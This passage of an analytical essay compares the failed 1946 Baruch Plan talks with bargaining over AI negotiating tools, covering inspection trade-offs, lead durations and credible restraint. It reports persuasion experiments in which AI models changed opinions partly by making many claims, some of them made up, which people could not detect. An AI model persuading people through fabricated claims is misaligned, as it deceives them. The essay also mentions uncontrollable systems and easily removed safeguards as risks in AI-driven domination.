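In each period, k is what the inspected state spends on a secret attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and G is how much better off the inspected state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. As before, δ is the discount factor. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

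Suppose that δ is 0.9, that an attempt costs 0.1 a period and has a 10 percent chance of success, and that without a deal the other state would tolerate these attempts instead of fighting. A deal then saves the expected cost of the attempts, which is about 0.53. If G is 2, inspection deters cheating when it has an 8 percent chance of exposing a failed attempt in each period. If G is 4, that chance must be about 50 percent. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of zero, the aim of both the American and Soviet plans of 1946, to need more monitoring than a limit of a hundred bombs, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides have many.

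The second requirement limits how much inspection a deal can allow. If more access also makes a successful attack easier, the inspecting state may eventually gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal. No deal is possible if one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

The model implies that if inspection carried no such danger, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors go anywhere. Fear of Soviet cheating therefore explains the failure of 1946 only if Moscow also had a reason to refuse that much access.

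Moscow had several reasons to refuse, including the secrets that inspections would have exposed. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worst in a closed society whose weapons sites hold other secrets. The Soviet programme closely fits that description. Prisoners built many of its plants, and surveyors looking for uranium would have crossed a devastated country whose weakness Stalin wanted to conceal. Britain had similarly resisted inspections between the world wars because the Admiralty feared they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down.

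Inspectors would also have gathered information that American war planners could use to choose targets in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe report that planners in the late 1940s found this immensely difficult because they knew so little about the country. Meanwhile, generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop called for preventive war in print. Truman did not adopt the idea, but Stalin could not rule out that he or a later president would.

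Most of the direct evidence about Soviet fears comes from later years. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1963 American government paper, according to which Moscow mainly feared giving away targets and, secondarily, objected to any rival source of authority on Soviet territory. In 1959 the Soviet government told the United Nations that information from inspections might harm a country's security if disarmament was still incomplete. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that records of internal Soviet discussions are not readily available, so their case rests heavily on public statements and American analysis.

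The Soviet objection to inspections was probably not just an excuse for Stalin to finish his first bomb, because it outlasted both him and the American nuclear monopoly. In 1959 Moscow agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets. But it resisted them at home through negotiations on nuclear testing and other weapons, long after it had its own bombs.

Technology and careful drafting eventually eased the problem. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty instead allowed intrusive but limited access. At a Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether an outgoing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the others. Satellites had already made it possible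 to count missile silos from space.

Negotiators in 1946 had no reliable way to limit what inspectors reported to violations. A neutral team might have done so, but Moscow would have had to believe that the inspectors were neutral and that American intelligence had not recruited any of them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. Better terms could have narrowed the area that surveyors entered first, or delayed their visits until the United States had given up more, but they could not have made a search of the whole country safe for the Soviet Union.

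### A bomb whatever Washington offered

The simplest explanation is that no offer would have stopped Stalin. He committed to building the bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. Smirnov and Zubok write in *Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death* that he set the task of eliminating the American monopoly and building a Soviet arsenal. According to a Times Higher Education review of Craig and Radchenko's book about the bomb and the Cold War, Stalin meant to have the bomb whatever it took, and Moscow had no equivalent of Henry Stimson.

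Stalin started his programme before Baruch presented his terms, so those terms cannot have driven him to start it. This does not show that he would have continued under every possible agreement. A ruler who doubted American promises would also have started building at once and kept building during the talks, since stopping would have left him with nothing if they failed. Likewise, the fact that the United States kept producing bombs during the talks does not prove that the plan's designers were insincere.

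The United States never made a more believable offer, which could have shown whether Stalin was determined to build the bomb regardless or was building it because he distrusted the Americans. Gromyko's certainty about Stalin, which is the best direct testimony, and the size of the Soviet programme make it likely that Stalin would have refused. He may have had motives that no arms treaty addressed, such as wanting his country to rank as the equal of the United States. If those motives were decisive, an earlier halt to American production would have deprived him of an argument but not changed his decision.

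### Bretton Woods and the Marshall Plan

Stalin also turned down American offers that had nothing to do with atomic weapons. Conway's *How Russia bossed the room at Bretton Woods* describes the enormous delegation the Soviet Union sent to the 1944 conference under Mikhail Stepanov. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin Had Chance to Join*, the Soviet Union was offered 13 percent of the votes. Only Britain and the United States, whose share was far larger, would have had more.

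Soviet economic experts studied the IMF and the World Bank carefully and favoured joining both. Political leaders overruled them, and the Soviet Union did not ratify the agreements by the deadline for founding members at the end of 1945. Klyausova (2016) found that scholars most often state that Moscow never officially explained why. The Foreign Ministry gave one reason in an internal memorandum of December 1945. The United States had not granted a loan that Moscow wanted, and the ministry thought that joining without it would look like yielding to pressure.

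Joining the IMF carried much less risk than accepting the Baruch Plan, because members could leave at any time and did not have to let inspectors search their territory. But they did have to report their gold holdings and production, which the Soviet Union kept secret. Czechoslovakia, which had joined before the communists took power there, had to leave the Fund in 1954 after it stopped supplying economic data. The Soviet refusal to join suggests that secrecy and independence mattered to Stalin even when there was no risk of inspectors helping an enemy choose targets.

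In the Marshall Plan talks, the Soviet Union and the Western powers again disagreed about which step should come first. Molotov arrived in Paris on 27 June 1947 with a large staff of advisers to meet Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, the British and French foreign ministers. He wanted each country to list its own needs and the United States to say how much it would give. Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint programme based on a survey of each country's resources. Molotov said this would violate national sovereignty and left on 2 July.

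His suspicions were partly correct. Soviet intelligence reported during the talks that American and British officials had already discussed the plan in London, including a larger role for German industry. George Kennan's planning staff had advised Marshall to design the offer so that eastern European countries would have to either loosen their economic ties to Moscow or exclude themselves. Bevin and Bidault had privately told the Americans they hoped the Soviet Union would not take part. Congress would also have been very reluctant to pay for Soviet reconstruction.

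Stalin then stopped his neighbours from accepting. The Czechoslovak government had agreed to attend the next conference in Paris, but he summoned its leaders to Moscow on 9 July and made them withdraw. If he had worried only about Soviet secrets, he could have let Czechoslovakia take the money. He evidently feared that American aid would weaken his control of eastern Europe, and the United States could not have removed that fear without giving up one of the plan's purposes.

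### Why the allies accepted

The western Europeans received American food, dollars and soldiers early, while they still had most of their freedom of action. If the United States had later broken its word, they would have kept what they had received. Under the Baruch Plan, Stalin would have had to give up his secrets first and wait years for his main benefit.

The allies also had less to fear from disclosure. American officials could read their newspapers, question their ministers and study their budgets without learning anything that would help overthrow their governments. A survey of Soviet uranium, unlike one of French coal production, could be used to plan bombing raids. The allies also trusted American intentions, as Glaser argues, so they could accept weaker guarantees.

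Western Europe and the Soviet Union also differed in what they would have without an agreement. Western Europe could not easily replace American money and protection. Stalin had an army, a protective belt of territory and a bomb programme that was three years from success. Ikenberry expects a large gap in power to help the leading state reach agreement, but the gap looked much smaller to Stalin, who thought he was about to close it.

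The contrast between allies and rivals is incomplete, because some allies also wanted their own bombs. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build one, although Britain depended on American money. Congress had stopped the sharing of atomic information with Britain, and Bevin did not want his country to rely on Washington. Britain tested its first device in 1952 and France followed in 1960. Both wanted the bomb even though they trusted the United States with their defence, so the Soviet Union probably refused partly because of the nature of the weapon, whatever the quality of the American offer.

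### Whether there was a missed opportunity

Those who think the United States missed an opportunity usually place it before June 1946. In 1944, before Hiroshima and Stalin's crash programme, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Stimson's proposal of September 1945 came after both, but it would still have offered a halt in production before the two sides had taken public positions.

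Later Soviet behaviour gives this view some support. Moscow accepted the principle of inspection in November 1946, after Skobeltsyn warned that its position looked bad, and by 1948 it had dropped its demand that the ban come first. A fairer American offer might have pressed Stalin harder to accept a deal or reveal that he would accept none. But Truman had stopped looking for a compromise by the time Moscow made these changes.

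Craig and Radchenko, by contrast, argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that there was very little chance of an agreement. In their view, partial cooperation could not protect anyone from the bomb, and no two nations were less prepared for total cooperation. They also stress that after news of Soviet atomic spying broke in early 1946, it would have been political suicide for Truman to give up the monopoly under any scheme that relied on trusting Moscow.

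Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Clearer policymaking and better information would probably not have saved the talks, and even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed. They think success would have required very different circumstances. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world, or the two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. Equality in both conventional and atomic forces would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Leaders might have worried far more about a long arms race, or the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

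Most of these changes were beyond any negotiator's power. The paper cites Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. But if one man's death could have changed the outcome, failure was less certain, and depended less on the structure of the rivalry, than the word "overdetermined" implies.

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors entered talks on President Eisenhower's proposal for an international atomic agency, and the Soviet Union was a founding member when the agency began work in 1957. Yet Soviet leaders kept refusing inspections of their weapons sites for another thirty years. This is rough evidence that a different leader in 1946 might have accepted more scientific cooperation but still rejected the surveyors on whom the American plan depended.

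Full international control was probably out of reach, because it had to overcome Stalin's ambitions and Soviet secrecy as well as doubts about Washington. A smaller agreement, such as a mutual pause in production with a few agreed visits, may have been more achievable, but neither government seriously tested the idea. Soviet plants were not yet making bomb material in 1946, so a pause would have constrained both sides only if it also limited construction. Stalin might well have refused, but Washington would have learned more from that refusal than from his rejection of a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage.

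Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the result. They therefore give more weight to how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions than to the failure of the talks. They also caution that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. The cables that Holloway examined add some evidence on the Soviet side, but most date from the last three months of 1946. They show Stalin approving the wording of Soviet proposals, and reveal very little about what he thought when Baruch's offer first reached him in June.

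## What a leader in AI tools could offer, and for how long

When the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, every government knew what the bomb could do. A government that offered to share its AI negotiating tools would find it harder to show what it was giving up, because researchers have tested such tools mainly on paid volunteers with little at stake. A rival may also have equally good tools before the two sides finish talking.

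### What AI has done in persuasion tests

The best evidence is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did.

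| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |

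Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. It still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims was a good predictor of how far people changed their minds, better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

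When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The effect on donations was also undetectable a few months later.

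A diplomat is harder to persuade than a survey participant. Delegations have instructions from home and days to reply, and they can ask their own AI to check a claim. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and the researchers caution that experienced negotiators might do better against it than debaters did. A leader might gain more by using such a system on the other country's voters shortly before a referendum on the treaty. It would still have to get those voters into a long conversation, which is difficult when nobody is paying them.

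### Mediation, bargaining and forecasting

A mediator needs different skills. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller arguing about a basketball jersey with a customer played by a language model. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an AI mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5, and others had one of 50 novice human mediators. The two sides could settle four issues: the refund, the customer's bad review of the seller, the seller's bad review of the customer, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most.

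The points show what a good mediator looks for. The customer put 57 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping their bad review online. The average seller put 39 on avoiding the refund and 30 on having the review removed. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays, the two sides get a total of 53 points on these issues. If the seller pays in full and the customer removes the review, they get 87.

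The AI mediators suggested significantly more trades of this kind than the novices and were better at reducing negative emotion. The evidence that they also produced better deals is weaker, as Hale and Gratch found only a marginally significant advantage for AI in disputes with more to gain from a trade. The mediators also had access to both sides' true priorities, which governments usually hide from each other.

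AI may be more useful before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that helps people prepare for mediation. In two controlled studies, people who used it reported being about as well prepared as people who had worked with professional mediators, though they were judging their own preparation soon afterwards.

Other researchers have let AI bargain directly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents, programs that calculate offers from their beliefs about the other side. The Bayesian agents pursued the largest gains but had many offers rejected, whereas people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. A leader that wants lasting consent should be wary of a tool that pushes for every possible concession. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), entrants to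 a competition wrote and refined instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. If good instructions account for much of an agent's success, part of a lead in AI tools may be a few pages of text that anyone who obtains it can copy.

Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to check, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, its ongoing benchmark. The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. A follower could judge a leader's forecasting tool by its published record, but no similar record exists for treaty drafting.

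### The missing evidence from diplomacy

None of these experiments involved governments. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 for evaluations of AI in foreign policy and found 12 relevant papers. They worked from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some. They also could not count secret evaluations, which may be the most informative.

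Pozniak and Sania give several reasons why it is difficult to test whether an AI tool makes good foreign policy. Negotiators can propose almost anything, including changes to the institutions that are supposed to enforce the deal. Governments hide what they want, and often want several things that conflict. Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the AI to see what would have changed. They therefore recommend testing smaller tasks and leaving people to combine the results. For example, it is feasible to test whether a tool can find contradictions in a draft treaty.

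This lack of evidence also makes it harder to trade a share in the tools for concessions. A government cannot easily show that its AI would have improved another government's last treaty, and may not know whether it would have. A cautious follower would probably ask for a trial before conceding anything.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long as four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

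But companies overtake each other much faster than countries do. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For a government, this lag is a better guide to how long a lead lasts than the gap between companies.

Open-weight models give another estimate. Their developers publish the trained model, so any government can run it on its own computers. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate was three months. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months, not four. The frontier moves in jumps, which probably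 explains much of the difference.

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, about seven times as long as the average Chinese lag in AI and 12 times as long as the lag of open-weight models. Diplomacy has not sped up to match. Baruch's proposal took six and a half months to reach a nonbinding vote in the UN commission. A government that began similar talks with a seven-month lead might find by the end of them that its rivals already had tools as good as those it first offered.

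In the earlier worked example, if each period is a year, a leader that expects four years of advantage should hold out for at least 55 percent of what is in dispute. A leader that expects seven months should accept 47 percent, because avoiding conflict is worth more to it than such a short lead.

However, a follower that stays seven months behind never catches up, because by the time it gets today's tools, the leader has better ones. Whether the follower is still at a disadvantage then depends on the task. If a tool only has to be good enough to find the flaws in a treaty, the disadvantage ends when the follower's tool reaches that level. If the two sides use their tools against each other, the lag may matter every time.

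### Why a general lead may misstate a lead in tools

Neither government would be negotiating over an average score on an index, and the gap varies by test. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trail by about seven months, not four. NDTV reports that in cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, however, found that the general gap between open and closed models had widened slightly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost half.

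A lead in tools could also last longer than a general lead because a useful negotiating system needs more than a good model. A foreign ministry could improve its system using decades of records from past talks, which a rival could not download. Diplomats also need time to learn when to trust the system's advice, so whoever starts first has an advantage.

But the lead could be shorter if older models are good enough. The GPT-5 version that wrote the AI mediator's messages for Hale and Gratch dates from August 2025, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch index. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores slightly higher. So within nine months, any government could probably have built a similar mediator without asking an American company.

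### What has changed since 1945

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories, so Truman could offer them to an international authority if Congress agreed. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government can promise access only if a company consents or the law compels it to provide access. The company may later change the model or raise its price. Which model is best also changes often, so a government that promised to share the best one might have to deal with several companies in a year.

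The company that supplies the model may gain influence of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a dispute have equal access to the same AI, its developer can favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will produce arguments for. Pozniak and Sania add that a ministry can become so dependent on one supplier that switching is difficult, and that allies who share a supplier may all make the same mistake at once.

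AI also spreads much more easily than atomic weapons. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. The leader therefore cannot rely for long on offering rivals access alone, since they can expect to have something similar anyway.

AI also has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to control. Advanced chips come closest, because training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. Running a finished model for one delegation takes far fewer chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in Situational Awareness (2024) that someone could pass on the most important algorithmic secrets in an hour's call.

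Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why this makes AI in general a poor subject for arms control. They borrow two tests from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when a country has not built the technology into much of its economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI fails both tests. Negotiating tools probably fail them even more clearly, since the same model can draft both treaties and sales contracts. An agreement about such tools would therefore have to cover how governments use and share them, because it could not prevent anyone from having them.

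Nobody knows whether better tools will eventually stop being more useful. A country with enough bombs to destroy its enemy gains little from having more. Similarly, in the dispute over the jersey, a better mediator cannot help once both sides have found the best deal. But better analysis may keep improving a climate treaty with hundreds of clauses and a fifty-year life for a long time. If so, a promise to share today's model would soon lose its value, and the follower would also need a right to the next one.

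Finally, the leader could use its tools to negotiate the agreement about sharing them. The United States could use the atomic bomb as a threat, but not to draft a treaty. A wary follower might put off signing until its own tools were good enough to examine the text, but by then the offer would have lost much of its value. The leader could avoid this delay by agreeing to negotiate this one treaty with an open-weight model that both sides can inspect. It would give up some advantage in the drafting, but that is a small loss if the follower would otherwise refuse to sign.

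### Terms a leader could offer

None of these studies sets out a bargain over negotiating tools. The five terms below are inferences from their results and the two American cases.

**Access.** The leader could let other governments use its best tools. In return it might want support for its preferred rules, or a promise to use its system in future talks between them. Access to a hosted service loses its value as others catch up, and the leader can end it. A copy of the model would be a more lasting offer, because other governments could keep it, as western Europe kept its Marshall aid. But the leader would lose control of how they used it, and the copy would slowly go out of date.

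**Joint operation.** The two sides could run a mediator or a compliance auditor together, with staff from both and perhaps from neutral countries. This addresses the risk that whoever runs an AI mediator may learn what each side would settle for. The leader would want others to bring their disputes to the new body, and would probably ask for a large share of the votes in it, as the United States did at the IMF. The arrangement could easily outlast the lead, because the body could replace its original model with a better one from another country and keep its staff, procedures and records.

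**Shared standards for evidence.** The parties could agree to source every factual claim in a negotiating paper so the other side can check it, and to submit no more pages than the other side can read in the time allowed. The persuasion experiments suggest that the leader would give up a real advantage by agreeing to this, since the AI's edge came from making many claims quickly, whether or not they were true. In return, the leader could ask others to accept its methods for testing tools and auditing compliance. These standards are probably the most durable of the terms because they do not depend on who has the best model, and they would also protect the leader if it fell behind.

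**A say over updates.** A government may test and approve a tool, then find that it has been replaced a month later. It could ask for notice of changes, time to test them, and the right to keep the old version until a negotiation ends. The leader would want a limit on how long others could delay an update, and the same rights over their tools later. Even two months of testing would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead, and would last longer than most models stay at the top of the index. These rights would outlast the lead if they applied to any tool the parties use together. If they covered only the leader's product, others could make them worthless by switching to another.

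**Limits on use against others.** The leader could promise not to use its AI to lobby the other country's voters during talks, or to search confidential submissions for information it could use elsewhere. It would want the same promise from other countries, to protect its own voters once those countries had caught up. This is the closest of the five to Ikenberry's idea of restraint, but the hardest to check, because a government can search documents in secret, or hire a private firm to run a campaign and deny any connection.

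The terms lose value at different speeds. Access is worth most at the beginning, so the leader could offer it early in exchange for standards and procedures that will still matter in ten years. A follower that expects to catch up in seven months will not concede much for access alone. It may still agree, since the standards would protect it during those months and joint operation would let it help run tools it could not yet build.

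### Whether to win first or avoid the race

Two groups of writers give opposite advice to a country that leads in AI. Both write about advanced AI in general, especially superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and neither discusses a lead in negotiating tools.

Aschenbrenner advises the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. He thinks an arms control treaty signed before then would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could get far ahead within months. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left both sides with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He therefore wants the United States to build a lead of about two years, because a two-month lead would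 leave no time to slow down for safety. Once it was clearly going to win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In what he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would gain a lead, even a temporary one, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same deal. His version is closer to Ikenberry's bargain, because the coalition starts sharing with friendly countries while it is still competing with hostile ones.

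Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and conclude that this is the best reason not to race. If a rival believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack the data centres first. If the rival could steal the results, the United States would not keep its lead. A project that succeeded might still produce a system that nobody could control. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to overthrow the democracy it was supposed to protect.

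They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

or when p is greater than one in nine. Verification would therefore not have to be perfect. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If winning were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other. If it were worth more than 10, even certainty would not be enough. Aschenbrenner, who thinks that American leadership is the main hope for safety, would presumably put it far above 2. The two sides disagree mostly about how much a country would gain by winning, and mathematics cannot settle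 that.

History supports Katzke and Futerman's doubts more than Aschenbrenner's plan. Aschenbrenner says that the United States used its nuclear lead to create the non-proliferation regime, offering help with peaceful uses in exchange. But the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, which the United States offered in 1946 while it had a nuclear monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had large arsenals and a common interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Aschenbrenner's plan also asks China to accept a promise of non-interference when the United States would have the least need to keep it. However, the Baruch Plan was also a failed attempt to avoid a race, and Katzke and Futerman may be too confident that governments will recognise the danger in time.

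The case for winning before making an offer is weaker for negotiating tools. A better tool for drafting treaties does not leave other countries defenceless, so it would not give the leader a decisive victory that let it dictate terms. While the leader waits for such a victory, the tools it could have offered become common. The case against racing is also weaker. A rival is unlikely to bomb a data centre over treaty-drafting tools, and a government can safely improve its tools while it shares them. For tools alone, the better course is probably to compete and make an early offer.

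A government that followed this course would still have to decide which model to share. The best negotiating tools will probably run on the most capable general models, which Aschenbrenner wants to keep from China. Sharing the newest model, even as a hosted service, would let rivals study the system the leader most wants to protect. But a model that is four months old would offer them little that they could not download for free.

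## How an AI leader could make its restraint believable

A rival can test an older model it receives, but it can't test a government's promise about how it will use its newest one, because the rival has to decide today whether it will be safe once that government is stronger. Patell and Guest consider the hardest version of this problem, in which AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, letting it get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They look for ways to reassure rivals beforehand.

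Patell and Guest are not sure that any such advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Rivals might fear the advantage enough to attack anyway. Patell and Guest also reject the objection that reassurance benefits only the enemy. A war against a near-equal would severely harm the United States even if it won, and at times during the Cold War the country designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

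### Power and intentions can both change

Most promises are believable because breaking them would bring a penalty. But the penalty might hardly matter to a government that had gained enormous power from AI. A $100 billion penalty that looks severe now might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that an election may replace the people who decide, or those people may change their minds once domination becomes possible. No official has ever held power of that kind, so past conduct is a poor guide to how an official would use it.

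They analyse both problems with a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It makes a gesture of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. Domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 100 from it.

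Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. Even a rival that is certain of the leader's present intentions will hold off only if

p ≤ c / V,

where c is the cost of the war to the rival and V is what the rival would lose through domination. With these numbers the limit is 20 percent. If the advantage were more than one presidential term away, a rival could easily think the chance was higher than that.

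### Gestures that an exploiter would copy

The United States could tie its hands by publicly declaring that it will respect other countries' sovereignty, since breaking its word would then damage its reputation. Suppose that damage is worth 30. An aggressive leader would make the declaration to avoid the war and break its word later, for a net gain of 70. If the damage were worth more than 100, the leader would still make the declaration but would keep it, so the rival would be safe without learning which kind of leader it faced.

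Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone is worth so much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a country that no longer needs their cooperation.

A leader can try to show that it is serious by paying a sunk cost, which it pays now regardless of what it does later. A restrained leader would pay at most 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate, so it will pay any price that a restrained leader would. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later but do not depend on how the leader behaves, so an aggressive leader would pay those too.

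Reducible costs work better. The leader pays up front and recovers some of the money later, depending on what it does. Bomb shelters are the standard example. They are expensive to build but reduce losses in a war, so a government that builds them shows it is ready to fight. A leader that wants to show restraint needs the reverse, an expense it recovers by keeping the peace, such as a refundable deposit. An exploiter would forfeit a deposit of 50, but if the deposit were more than 100, it would do better to behave and get its money back.

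A promise or a deposit can expose an aggressive leader only in the unusual case where the leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it prefers an early war. In the example, it would have to expect to lose at least 20 from restraint, and the penalty for breaking its word would have to be at least 120. It would then refuse to promise anything, and the refusal would show that it was aggressive.

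A leader that planned to exploit its advantage would not want a guarantee that truly prevented it from doing so, but it would have every reason to fake one. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their own government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the trained model can easily undo many of the usual safeguards. A rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret second system. Even a harmless system might help scientists invent a weapon or engineers build a less restricted successor.

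They suggest some less ambitious steps for the near future. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before a first strike. The wording would need care, since a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involve troops and last more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and be over sooner. New rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire by leading rivals to think that such weapons were on the way.

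Patell and Guest think that no single such step would be enough, but that several together might be, because real rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to dominate. The rival would put the overall chance of American domination at 7.5 percent, well below the 20 percent at which war becomes attractive in the example. The United States would only need to keep the rival's fears from growing. If the rival also expected to catch up, the reassurance would not have to last forever.

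### Chips held as a deposit

If the date for returning a deposit is fixed in advance, an exploiter can wait, collect the money and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore propose a deposit of AI chips, which the United States could leave in place indefinitely and still use. It would house many of them in a country over which it has little control, and would train and run its models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

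The size of the deposit is harder to settle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, at about $500,000. At that price, a $100 billion deposit would be 3.2 million chips drawing about 2.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Congress would probably refuse to place so much under a foreign government's control, and even a deposit this large might not deter a country that expected to dominate the world. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy, or could consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

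A country with overwhelming military power might also take its chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack on the rival began. The United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, which is harder than striking one.

American export controls point to another difficulty. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026), the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. American companies could therefore still fill a data centre in Malaysia. But Beijing would know that a Malaysian government that needed American licences for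 its own chips would be reluctant to seize American ones.

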